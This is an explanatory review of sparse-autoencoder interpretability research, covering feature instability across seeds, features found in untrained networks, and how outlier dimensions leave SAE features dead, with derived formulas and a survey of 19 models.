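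Individually, the unstable features affect GPT-2's predictions less than the stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable features from the SAE's reconstructions, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

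Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different but valid ways of describing the same region of activation space. To test this, they built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the other 80, but a feature in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the directions of unstable features from one run largely spanned the same space as those from another. But that space's effective dimension is about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so we would expect some overlap between runs anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

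To get more stable features, they also pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features, but the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

### Feature splitting and canonical units

Changing the dictionary size also changes the features, because larger dictionaries tend to split a concept across several narrower features. This feature splitting may be why Adams and colleagues found several helix features instead of one. If so, whether researchers find a single helix feature in ESM-2 depends partly on the dictionary size they choose.

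In *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues argued against the idea that a large enough dictionary would reach basic units that can't be split further. A canonical set of units would be the one correct way to divide up a network's activations. As Gerasimov and colleagues summarize the argument, features vary with dictionary size and can be merged across dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose describe how a "meta-SAE", trained on the feature directions of another SAE, can break those directions down further. A feature for spaniel ears, for instance, might be a sum of directions for ears, long fur and dogs.

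This shows that SAEs don't reliably find a network's basic units, though such units could still exist. It is another reason to distrust counts of a network's concepts, such as Kendiukhov's for Geneformer.

### Tying features to the data

Vision SAEs are also unstable across seeds. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (*Archetypal SAE*, 2025) measured stability as the average cosine similarity between features after one-to-one matching, and got 0.54 for TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2. They interpret a value near 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts survive a change of seed, but the same average could arise if nearly every feature had a mediocre match.

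Their solution is to restrict where features can point. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and take the centre $c_j$ of each. Every feature direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction $\lambda_i$:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j + \lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

Training adjusts the weights and the correction but keeps the centres fixed. Only the correction lets a feature point outside the range of the real activations. With it, stability on DINOv2 rose to 0.93, while the variation explained stayed at about 89%.

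Part of this gain may come from the initialisation. In the published pseudocode, feature 1 starts at the first cluster centre, feature 2 at the second, and so on. If every run uses the same centres, the runs begin with identical dictionaries, so similar final dictionaries are unsurprising. High stability would then show that the method is consistent, which is useful, but not that it has found concepts the network uses.

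Fel and colleagues have some separate evidence on that point from collages of four objects drawn from a known set of 9 to 20. They gave the SAE one feature per object in the set, then measured how accurately the best single feature predicted whether each object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with a TopK SAE to 94% with the archetypal SAE. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the set, so the improvement is larger than it looks. However, cluster centres probably suit this test well, because pictures that share an object tend to cluster together.

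### One dictionary for several networks

A concept that several networks represent is less likely to be an accident of one of them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one set of 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. Each network has its own encoder and decoder. At every training step, one network's encoder converts its activations into features, and the decoders must reconstruct the activations of all three networks from those features.

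More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three networks. Features can be active equally often without being active on the same patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature that was active in one network was active in the other two at the same time. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. DINOv2 had the lowest overall proportion, 27%. It also had features of its own, including some for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

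Training favors features that work for all three networks, so the agreement is closer to a successful probe than to three independent discoveries. It shows that each network contains enough information to compute the feature. Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the features most often active together are the most important for reconstruction. But they counted joint activations, and a frequently active feature will tend to score highly on both measures.

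They then compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each network separately. At a lenient threshold of 0.5, only 23% of features matched for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the standard transformer. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss, but differences between random seeds could also explain the mismatch. Comparing two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network, at the same threshold, would show how much of the mismatch comes from retraining alone.

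### Following features while a network learns

The same difficulty affects attempts to track how features develop. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) and fitted SAEs to its class token at many epochs and layers. To find a feature at another epoch or layer, they applied its original SAE to the activations there and also looked for the most similar feature in the SAE trained there. They matched features by correlating their activations across images, rather than by comparing their directions, and kept the higher of the two correlations.

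Features moved between layers mostly early in training, usually towards earlier layers. Where the effect was strongest, they moved about 2.5 layers on average. At most 4% of features moved to deeper layers. Later layers stabilised sooner than early ones. Features also became more specific during training. Of the features examined from epoch 1, 8% responded mainly to one class of image, compared with 33% from epoch 300.

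The change in specificity is easier to trust than the movement of features, because measuring it doesn't require following any individual feature. A feature can seem to vanish from a layer because the SAE there learned a different dictionary. Applying the original SAE partly guards against this, but only while the feature's direction stays roughly the same. Järve and colleagues leave repetition with several seeds to future work. Training two SAEs on the same epoch and layer would show how much features appear to change when the network hasn't changed.

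### Features from untrained networks

Repeated training can't show whether the network had to learn anything for a feature to appear. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training TopK SAEs on trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in a text had activated the feature.

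For the largest model, the scores with trained and random weights overlapped. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks do well because a word normally has the same input vector each time, so the SAE can learn a feature for "lion" that is accurately described as "the word lion", just as it could still find features for single amino acids in the shuffled ESM-2.

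Features from networks with random weights mostly responded to one or a few words in every layer, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average description score doesn't show that SAEs learn more from trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more. The gap between trained and random networks was also clearer in the smallest models, and they cite work on chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

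This criticism applies most to description scores for protein and vision features. These include the scores for Claude's descriptions of InterPLM features and the image scores from Chiaburu and colleagues, who note that Gujral and colleagues also relied partly on such scores for ESM-2. The criticism applies less to InterPLM's matches with Swiss-Prot, since none remained when Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights. Probes also need to be compared with probes on untrained networks, because if melting temperature depends largely on amino-acid composition, features from an untrained network might predict it nearly as well. The criticism also applies less to steering and replacement tests, because they measure effects on a trained network's output.

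When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, few features recurred across seeds, although their descriptions could still score well. This result may not carry over to proteins. GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 features can't give each token its own feature, and each run may group the tokens differently. With only 20 standard amino acids, features for single amino acids could recur in every run even if the network had learned nothing. Protein and DNA studies therefore need to test untrained networks as well as repeat the training.

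### Using a dictionary that might not recur

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of the features a network truly uses. Such a decomposition is enough when something other than the SAE can confirm the result. For example, an InterPLM feature suggested a missing Nudix label, which InterPro confirmed, so it doesn't matter whether a second SAE would have found the same feature. It also doesn't matter if the feature suggests a mutation that can be tested in the laboratory, or if it steers a model reliably and researchers keep using the same SAE.

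Claims about the network as a whole need more than one dictionary. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features in order to verify, for example, that it will never lie, but they can't do this with a list that changes with the seed. A single dictionary also can't show that the network lacks a concept, because the next run might find it. Kendiukhov makes this kind of claim in concluding that Geneformer encodes almost no regulatory logic. Repeating the search with several seeds would test that conclusion and take little compute.

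## Outlier dimensions and unused features across 19 models

Comparing features between training runs is only worthwhile if the features become active, and on some networks most never do. Simon and colleagues traced this to outlier dimensions, whose average is large relative to how much they vary from token to token. They surveyed 19 models to measure how closely outlier dimensions are associated with inactive features.

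### Outlier dimensions and outlier tokens

An outlier dimension affects every token, whereas outlier tokens, like those in CLIP, are a few tokens with very large activations. The table shows one of each, with made-up activations for four tokens in a network with three dimensions.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Token B | −2 | 51 | 1 |
| Token C | 0 | 49 | 300 |
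| Token D | 1 | 50 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Standard deviation | 1.2 | 0.7 | 130 |

Dimension 2 is an outlier dimension because its average is about 71 times its standard deviation. Token C is an outlier token because of its value in dimension 3. That value also gives dimension 3 a high average, but it raises the standard deviation even more. The average is only 0.6 times the standard deviation, so dimension 3 is not an outlier dimension.

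Making token C's value larger would not change this. If a dimension has the same large value on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is zero on the rest, its average divided by its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When 2% of tokens have the large value, the ratio is 0.14 whether that value is 300 or 300,000, so rare outlier tokens can't turn a dimension into an outlier dimension.

Other researchers use similar names for slightly different things. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies single activation values that are enormous on a few tokens. It distinguishes these from "outlier features", an older term for dimensions that are large on many tokens. By that older definition, the paper reports 10 outlier features in one LLaMA 2 model and 25 in another, none of which contained a massive activation. An outlier feature also need not be an outlier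 dimension in the sense used here, because a dimension that alternates between +10 and −10 is large on every token but has an average of zero.

### What outlier tokens do

In LLaMA 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in two fixed dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median value was 0.2. When they set four of these activations to zero in one layer, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 69% to 37%, but when they set them to their average values instead, accuracy stayed at 69%. The model evidently relies on these activations as constants and doesn't use them to carry information about the text.

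*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) measured the length of each patch's activation at the output of the largest DINOv2 model. Most were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These long activations appeared only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, and only after the first third of training.

To test whether outlier tokens hold information about the whole image, Darcet and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activation of one patch from each image. The classifier identified the aircraft type correctly 17% of the time with ordinary patches and 79% of the time with outlier patches.

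They then added a few extra tokens, called registers, to give the network somewhere else to store this information. Registers start with the same learned values for every image and are discarded at the end. When they trained networks with registers, the outlier patches disappeared. Registers also improved a method that finds objects from DINOv2's activations without labels, raising its score on one set of photographs from 35 to 55. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to avoid the retraining by editing the neurons that create the outlier tokens.

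Sun and colleagues instead see registers as constants, like the massive activations in language models. Their evidence comes from a DINOv2 model with registers, in which they replaced every register's activation in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. The registers could then no longer hold any information about the current image, but ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

The two findings are compatible. Darcet and colleagues showed that outlier patches contain information about the image in a network without registers. Sun and colleagues showed that a network with registers can classify images without storing such information in the registers. The information could still be useful for other tasks, such as finding objects.

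Outlier tokens are unlikely to leave most of an SAE's features unused, because the SAE still trains on ordinary activations from about 98% of patches. Outlier dimensions are a bigger problem because they affect every token.

### Dead features in trained SAEs

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features and $k = 64$ on a middle layer of each of 14 models. They tried several learning rates for each model and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated on 100,000 held-out tokens. Gao and colleagues used far more tokens, but Simon and colleagues report that the percentage of dead features had levelled off by 100,000.

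Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, and SAEs could be trained with no dead features on all the language models. On AlphaFold3, over 70% of features were dead, and most were dead on many of the other protein and vision models. Gao and colleagues' extra loss for dead features helped on some models, but in the worst cases at least 75% of features stayed dead.

Most of the dictionary for AlphaFold3 was unused, but the exact share is uncertain. Simon and colleagues give 72% when they introduce the problem and 98% in an appendix on how slowly dead features recover. They don't explain the difference, which may come from different training lengths or learning rates.

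The share of dead features can also differ greatly between layers of the same model. In ESM3, it ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, with the same SAE settings. These layers belong to the same network and share the same training data, so the difference can't be due to ESM3 being a protein model. It must come from something about the activations that changes from layer to layer.

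### Measuring outlier severity

To measure how far a layer's average activation outweighs its variation, Simon and colleagues use outlier severity,

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the vectors of each dimension's mean and standard deviation over all tokens, and the bars stand for a vector's length.

For example, suppose a network with two dimensions has the activation (10, 1) on half of its tokens and (10, −1) on the other half. The averages are (10, 0), a vector of length 10, and the standard deviations are (0, 1), a vector of length 1, so the outlier severity is 10/1 = 10. If the first dimension were always 0, the outlier severity would be 0.

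γ depends only on the lengths of the two vectors, not on whether the offset is in one dimension or spread over several. One dimension with an average of 1,000 gives about the same γ as ten dimensions with averages of 316 each. In the survey, γ was below 1 for GPT-2's middle layer, about 8 for ESM3's, and about 15 for AlphaFold3.

#### Why each token is normalized first

Before computing γ, Simon and colleagues rescale each token's activation vector to the same length. Otherwise, differences in length would hide the outlier dimensions.

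Suppose the network in the example also produces activations ten times as long, so that (10, 1), (10, −1), (100, 10) and (100, −10) are equally common. The averages are now (55, 0) and the standard deviations are about (45, 7.1), so γ falls to 1.2. The new activations point in the same two directions as the old ones, so rescaling reduces the four activations to (0.995, 0.0995) and (0.995, −0.0995), and γ returns to 10.

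The rescaled value is the relevant one because an untrained TopK SAE has the same dead features whether or not the activations are rescaled. Its biases start at zero, so making an activation ten times longer makes every pre-activation ten times larger, without changing which ones are positive or which are the $k$ largest.

The table shows how much rescaling changed γ in five of the models.

| Model | Median ratio of γ with rescaling to γ without | Range across layers |
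|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 5.3 | 1.1–16.9 |
| ModernBERT-Large | 4.3 | 1.0–10.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2.5 | 1.0–4.3 |
| ESM3 | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 |
| AlphaFold3 | 1.1 | one layer only |

Rescaling makes little difference for the two protein models, whose tokens already have similar lengths, but it reverses the conclusion for DINOv3-7B. Without rescaling, the rank correlation between γ and dead features across that model's layers was −0.61, so layers that seemed to have milder outliers tended to have more dead features. Simon and colleagues explain that token lengths varied most in the layers with the most severe outlier dimensions, which lowered the measured γ most where it should have been highest.

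The argument for this correction comes from how the SAE works and doesn't depend on the survey's results. This matters because the correction turns an unwelcome correlation into a welcome one, which could reasonably worry readers.

### How well γ predicts dead features

For the main part of the survey, Simon and colleagues looked at untrained SAEs on almost every layer of the 19 models, 454 layers in total.

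| Type of model | Models | Layers | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, two of ModernBERT | 87 | Web text |
| Vision | Two sizes of DINOv2, two of DINOv3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 121 | CIFAR-10 images |
| Protein | Three sizes of ESM-2, ESM3, two sizes of ProGen2, gLM2, AlphaFold3 | 215 | Protein sequences |
| DNA | Evo 1 | 31 | DNA from a public archive |

Simon and colleagues counted dead features in two ways. The first count includes features whose pre-activation is never positive on any token, which would be dead even in an SAE that used only ReLU. The second includes features that never rank among the $k$ largest. The Spearman correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for the first count and 0.89 for the second. They also derived formulas that predict both shares from γ without being fitted to the survey's results.

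These correlations are strong, but the 454 layers are not independent. In most of these networks, each layer adds its output to the activation it received, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. The number of models, 19, is a more cautious sample size, and several of these are different sizes of the same model. The relationship also holds within model families, though, so the correlation is unlikely to merely reflect a difference between, say, protein and language models. In artificial activations where Simon and colleagues set γ themselves, the number of dead features always rose with γ.

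The correlations are for untrained SAEs, and many features that start out dead recover during training. An untrained SAE on layer 11 of GPT-2 has 33% dead features, and one on layer 25 of ModernBERT-Large has 51%. But Simon and colleagues could get rid of all the dead features when they trained SAEs on middle layers of these models. A high γ is therefore a warning sign, but researchers can't infer from it what share of features will be dead after training.

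### Limits of the sample

The vision results come from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. DINOv2 cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so if a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged to the common size of 224 by 224, each patch covers just four of the original pixels. Such blurry patches may produce less varied activations than patches of ordinary photographs do, which would raise γ. They may also produce more outlier tokens, which Darcet and colleagues found on patches that closely resemble their neighbours. The high death rates for vision models might therefore be partly due to the images. Repeating the measurement on ImageNet would be an easy way to check this.

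The figure of over 70% for AlphaFold3 comes from only one layer. Because the layers of ESM3 differ so much, this figure may not be typical of AlphaFold3 as a whole.

The survey covers DNA models least well. Simon and colleagues ran only one model, Evo 1, on DNA. They included gLM2, which was built for genomic data, but gave it protein sequences. They did not test Evo 2, so their results don't show whether outlier dimensions affect Goodfire's Evo 2 SAE, where the prophage feature was found. They also did not test Geneformer or scGPT. Fewer than 1% of the features in Kendiukhov's SAEs for those two models were dead, so SAEs trained on models of biological data don't always have many dead features.

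The language models also differ from the other models in size, not just domain. None of the five language models has more than about 410 million parameters, whereas the protein and vision models range up to several billion. Large language models might well have more severe outlier dimensions than GPT-2. But size can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained SAE on the first layer of the 35-million-parameter ESM-2 has 82% dead features.

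### Outlier dimensions in protein models

Other researchers had already found outlier dimensions in work that did not study SAEs. For example, Sun and colleagues found that dimension 927 of MAE, a vision transformer, was large on every token, although the model had no massive activations.

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized and continuous embedding compressions of protein sequence and structure*, found a more extreme case in ESMFold, which uses the 3-billion-parameter language model ESM-2 to predict protein structure. They wanted to compress the activations that ESMFold's language model passes to its structure-prediction module. Some of the 1,024 dimensions had averages up to 3,000 times those of others, and the same dimensions were large regardless of the protein. The pattern began to build up inside ESM-2.

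When Lu and colleagues set the three largest dimensions to zero, the average TM-score of the structure predictions fell from 0.97 to 0.14 on 64 randomly chosen proteins. The TM-score measures accuracy, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

The large values therefore can't be deleted as noise, but this experiment doesn't show whether ESMFold needs the information in these dimensions or only a large constant. Setting each dimension to its average would have shown which, as it did for LLaMA 2. Lu and colleagues instead normalized each dimension before compressing the activations.

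An SAE can handle the offset in a similar way through its bias, which it adds back after decoding, so nothing is lost.

#### A link to disordered regions

The variation in an outlier dimension can also carry some information. In the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, Villegas Garcia found that dimension 1542 had an average activation several orders of magnitude higher than that of a typical dimension. The same dimension was the outlier in every layer, probably because each layer adds to the previous activation instead of replacing it.

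Dimension 1542 seemed to behave differently in disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no fixed structure. To test this, Villegas Garcia took 3,513 proteins from MobiDB, a database of these regions, and trained a separate probe on each dimension to predict which amino acids are disordered. In layer 20, dimension 1542 predicted disorder better than any other single dimension, but a probe on the whole activation did considerably better.

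Villegas Garcia suggests that disordered regions might play a role similar to punctuation in text. Massive activations in language models tend to occur on full stops and other tokens with little meaning. Dimension 1542 has a high value everywhere and a much higher one on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a protein, so it is a mixture of the two kinds of outlier.

Only a correlation supports the comparison with punctuation. Disordered regions have a different mix of amino acids from structured ones, and the dimension might respond to that mix instead. Changing the dimension's value only in disordered regions and measuring the effect on ESM-2's predictions would be a better test of what it does.

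The finding means that an outlier dimension is worth keeping in an SAE's input after subtracting its average. If the dimension were 1,000 in structured regions and 1,100 in disordered ones, subtracting an average of 1,020 would leave −20 and 80. The SAE could still use the difference to learn a feature for disorder.

### Where outliers come from

Researchers have a fairly good explanation for outlier tokens in language models. In a transformer's attention step, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights must add up to 1, even when there is no useful information to collect. Sun and colleagues found that most of the weight then goes to the tokens with massive activations, which contribute almost the same vector every time and so in effect act as a constant.

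Small GPT-2 models trained with a learned constant in each attention step performed just as well as those trained without one, but never developed massive activations. This is good evidence about what causes massive activations, although the experiment covered only small models.

It is less clear why some networks develop outliers and others do not. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce outlier tokens, though model size, training length and training method all seem to matter. Comparatively little was known about when massive activations appear, so *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) follows nine Pythia models through more than 150 stages of training each.

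Less is known about outlier dimensions. Simon and colleagues cite work that traces outliers to the choice of optimizer and network design, but note that it deals mostly with large values on single tokens. They also cite Qiu and colleagues (2026), who argue that outlier dimensions rescale activations and so stabilize training. This is plausible because transformers repeatedly divide an activation by its overall size. One very large dimension increases that size, so all the other dimensions are smaller after the division. A network could use this to control their scale.

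Image generators may have a different source of outliers. They turn noise into a picture over many steps, and *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the size of their massive activations depends mainly on the step and very little on the text prompt. It also cites earlier work that found that the same dimensions are large at every position in the picture. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, γ may therefore depend on the step at which researchers collect the activations.

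Simon and colleagues don't explain why outlier severity differs so much between designs and subjects. Their 19 models differ in design, size, training task and data all at once, so the survey can't separate these causes. Training the same small transformer once on text and once on proteins, then measuring γ in every layer, would at least show how much of the difference depends on the data.

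## Why a large average activation leaves features unused

Before training, an SAE's features have random directions. If the average activation is large, whether a feature ever activates depends mostly on how its direction compares with that average, and much less on what the tokens contain. Simon and colleagues found that most of the damage from outlier dimensions is present before the first training step, and they derived formulas for how many features it affects. They had first suspected that these dimensions disrupt training slowly, by corrupting the gradients.

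### A constant shift and a varying signal

Let $w$ be a feature's row of the encoder matrix, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu$ be the average activation. In Simon and colleagues' baseline SAEs the biases start at zero, so the pre-activation is $w \cdot x$, which splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = \underbrace{w \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The shift is the same for every token. Only the signal depends on the token.

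In the two-dimensional network used to define outlier severity (γ), for example, half of the activations are (10, 1) and half are (10, −1). Their average is (10, 0), and γ is 10.

| Feature | Direction | Shift | Signal | Pre-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 | ±0.8 | 6.8 and 5.2 |
| B | (−0.6, 0.8) | −6 | ±0.8 | −5.2 and −6.8 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | ±1 | 1 and −1 |

Feature B points away from the average, so its pre-activation is negative on both kinds of token and it is never active. The same is true of about 47% of directions in this plane. Feature C's pre-activation is positive on one kind of token and negative on the other, which makes it the best of the three at telling them apart. But a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps only the largest pre-activation, which is feature A's on both kinds of token, so feature C is never active either.

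Features like B are never positive, while features like C are positive on some tokens but never among the $k$ largest.

### The share of features that are never positive

To get a random direction, Simon and colleagues draw $d$ numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector $g$ by its length. The product $g \cdot \mu$ is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is also normal, with a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|$. When $d$ is large, the length of $g$ is close to $\sqrt{d}$, so the shifts of different features approximately follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$.

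The squared length of $x - \mu$ is, on average, the sum of the variances of all the dimensions, $\|\sigma\|^2$. By the same argument as before, the signal has a typical standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of the shifts' standard deviation to the signal's is γ, so at a γ of 8 the shifts are spread eight times as widely.

This shows how the signal varies across features for a given token, but the next step depends on how it varies across tokens for a given feature. Simon and colleagues assume that this second distribution is also normal, and that the $N$ tokens in the evaluation set behave like independent draws. Neither assumption is exactly true. For instance, neighbouring amino acids in a protein have related activations, so their tokens are not independent.

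A feature with a negative shift becomes active if its signal exceeds the size of the shift on at least one token. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The number of tokens on which the signal exceeds $C$ standard deviations is, on average, $N(1 - \Phi(C))$. Setting this to 1 gives

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

which is 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. A feature whose shift is more than $C$ signal standard deviations below zero will probably never be positive. The cut-off isn't sharp, since a feature exactly on it still has about a 37% chance of never being positive. The size of the evaluation set makes little difference, as $C$ is 3.72 for 10,000 tokens and 4.75 for a million.

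It remains to find the share of features with such a low shift. Because the shifts are normal with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, this share is

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}}{\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so γ can be compared between AlphaFold3, which has 384 dimensions, and DINOv3-7B, which has 4,096. The share of unused features approaches zero as γ does. It approaches one half as γ grows, because half of all random directions point away from the average activation.

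### The share that never enters the top k

In a TopK SAE, a positive pre-activation isn't enough, because the feature must also rank among the $k$ largest of $n$. When γ is high, the shifts differ so much that the signals can hardly change the ranking, and nearly the same $k$ features come out on top for every token. The bar for entering the top $k$ is then close to a constant, namely the value that only $k$ of the $n$ shifts exceed:

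$$\text{bar} = t\,\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t$ is 2.42. A feature is dead if its shift plus the largest signal it is likely to get, $C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$, stays below the bar. The share of such features is

$$P(\text{never in the top } k) = \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Features that are never positive also fall below the threshold, so this share already includes them and should not be added to the first share.

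When γ is 8, roughly its value in ESM3's middle layer, $C/\gamma$ is 0.53. By the formulas, the share of features that are never positive is $\Phi(-0.53)$, or 30%, and the share that never enter the top 64 is $\Phi(2.42 - 0.53)$, or 97%. The table gives these shares for other values of γ.

| γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 | Difference (outranked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 3% |
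| 2 | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| 4 | 14% | 91% | 77% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | 67% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | 59% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% | 49.2% |

The top rows are rougher because the threshold varies from token to token when γ is low. They still show why SAEs can train easily on one model but not on another with a modestly higher γ. As γ increases from 1 to 4, the share of features that start out dead rises from almost none to nine in ten.

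Enlarging the dictionary adds few live features. With 8,192 features and a γ of 8, about 240 are alive before training. Quadrupling the dictionary to 32,768 while keeping $k$ at 64 also raises the activation a feature needs to rank in the top 64, so the formula gives only about 310 live features. A ReLU SAE doesn't rank its features, so the only ones dead at the start are those that are never positive, and the large average activation leaves at most half of the dictionary dead at that point.

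### Testing the formulas

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial activations, where they could set γ directly. They made 100 random directions in a 50-dimensional space, summed five of them to make each activation, and then added a constant to one dimension. Varying the constant gave γ values from about 1 to 50.

In a further test with 100-dimensional activations, they also varied the SAE, using dictionaries with 10 to 100 times as many features as activation dimensions and $k$ from 5 to 100. The share of dead features rose with γ for every combination. When they fixed the average at 50 and changed the spread instead, the results fell on the same curves. This confirms that the ratio between the average and the spread matters before training, not the size of the average alone.

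These tests mainly check the algebra, because the artificial activations nearly satisfy the assumptions, while real activations might not. Most layers in the 19-model survey lie close to the curve predicted for features that are never positive. The main exceptions are layers of ESM3 and the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 with γ between about 5 and 15, where 5% to 15% fewer features are dead than the formula predicts.

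#### Tokens with unusually strong signals

This happens because the signals in these layers have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In layer 8 of ESM3, the largest signal for one random direction was 4.5 standard deviations, close to the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution. In layer 29, it was 8.3, which was typical, as the median over 5,000 random directions was 8.0.

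The formula predicts that a feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations will be dead, but in layer 29 a few tokens still make it positive. If $C$ were 8.0 instead of 4.26, the predicted share of dead features at a γ of 15 would be 30% instead of 39%.

Simon and colleagues measured the tails with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and higher for heavier tails. Layers with a value near zero matched the formula to within 1%. In layers with a value above 0.5, the formula predicted 5% to 9% too many dead features. In ESM3, the tails were heaviest in the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

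A feature counts as alive even if it is active on only a few extreme tokens, such as three in 100,000, but it may not be useful because it does little to reconstruct the other tokens. The formula can also predict too few dead features when activations vary in only a handful of directions, as in Evo 1.

### How features revive during training

A dead feature's own weights get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the feature can revive only if something else in the SAE changes. Simon and colleagues tracked dead features during training on artificial activations for up to 2 million steps, or about 8 billion activations. They found that outranked features and never-positive features revive in different ways.

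Outranked features revive when the values of the features ranked above them fall. At first, the features that point closest to the direction of the average activation are active on every token, and they soon learn to reconstruct the average. They need large values to do this because every feature direction in the decoder has length 1. Their values rise until they reconstruct the average and then drop sharply, which lowers the value other features need to enter the top $k$. At a γ of 20, the outranked features revived within about 200,000 steps.

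Features that are never positive cannot become active until the bias $b$ moves towards the average activation $\mu$. The SAE subtracts $b$ before encoding, so this movement changes the shift from $w \cdot \mu$ to $w \cdot (\mu - b)$, which would be zero if $b$ reached $\mu$.

To check that the bias was responsible for the recovery of dead features, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs at a γ of 20 with the bias frozen. Outranked features revived on almost the same schedule as before. But the features that were never positive at the start all stayed dead, and their pre-activations didn't change. With a trainable bias, they recovered slowly, though some were still dead after 2 million steps. Because only the bias differed between the two runs, this is strong evidence that these features can recover only through changes to the bias.

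The bias learns more slowly when γ is high.

| γ | Share of the average that the bias has learned |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | About 99% after 200,000 steps |
| About 20 | About 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50% to 70% after 2 million steps |

The share of features that are never positive depends on the offset that remains after the bias has learned part of the average. If γ is 20 and the bias has learned 90% of the average, a tenth of the offset remains, equivalent to a γ of 2. If γ is 30 and the bias has learned 60%, the remaining offset is equivalent to a γ of 12. For random directions, the formula would give 2% never-positive features in the first case and 36% in the second. These figures are only a guide, because features are no longer random after so much training.

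When γ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Only half of the features can start out never positive, so many of the others must have died, or stayed outranked, during training.

#### Features that die while others revive

The drop that lets outranked features in also pushes some active features below zero, so they become never positive. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. There was almost none at a γ of 8. At 14, the share of outranked features fell by 52 percentage points and the share of never-positive features rose by 15. At 30, the outranked share fell by 32 points and the never-positive share rose by 31, so the total share of dead features hardly changed, even though a third of the dictionary had gone from outranked to never positive.

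The bias can increase the number of unused features before reducing it. As the bias moves towards the average activation, it raises the pre-activations of features that point away from the average and lowers the pre-activations of features that point towards it. Pre-activations that have just fallen below zero are then pushed further down.

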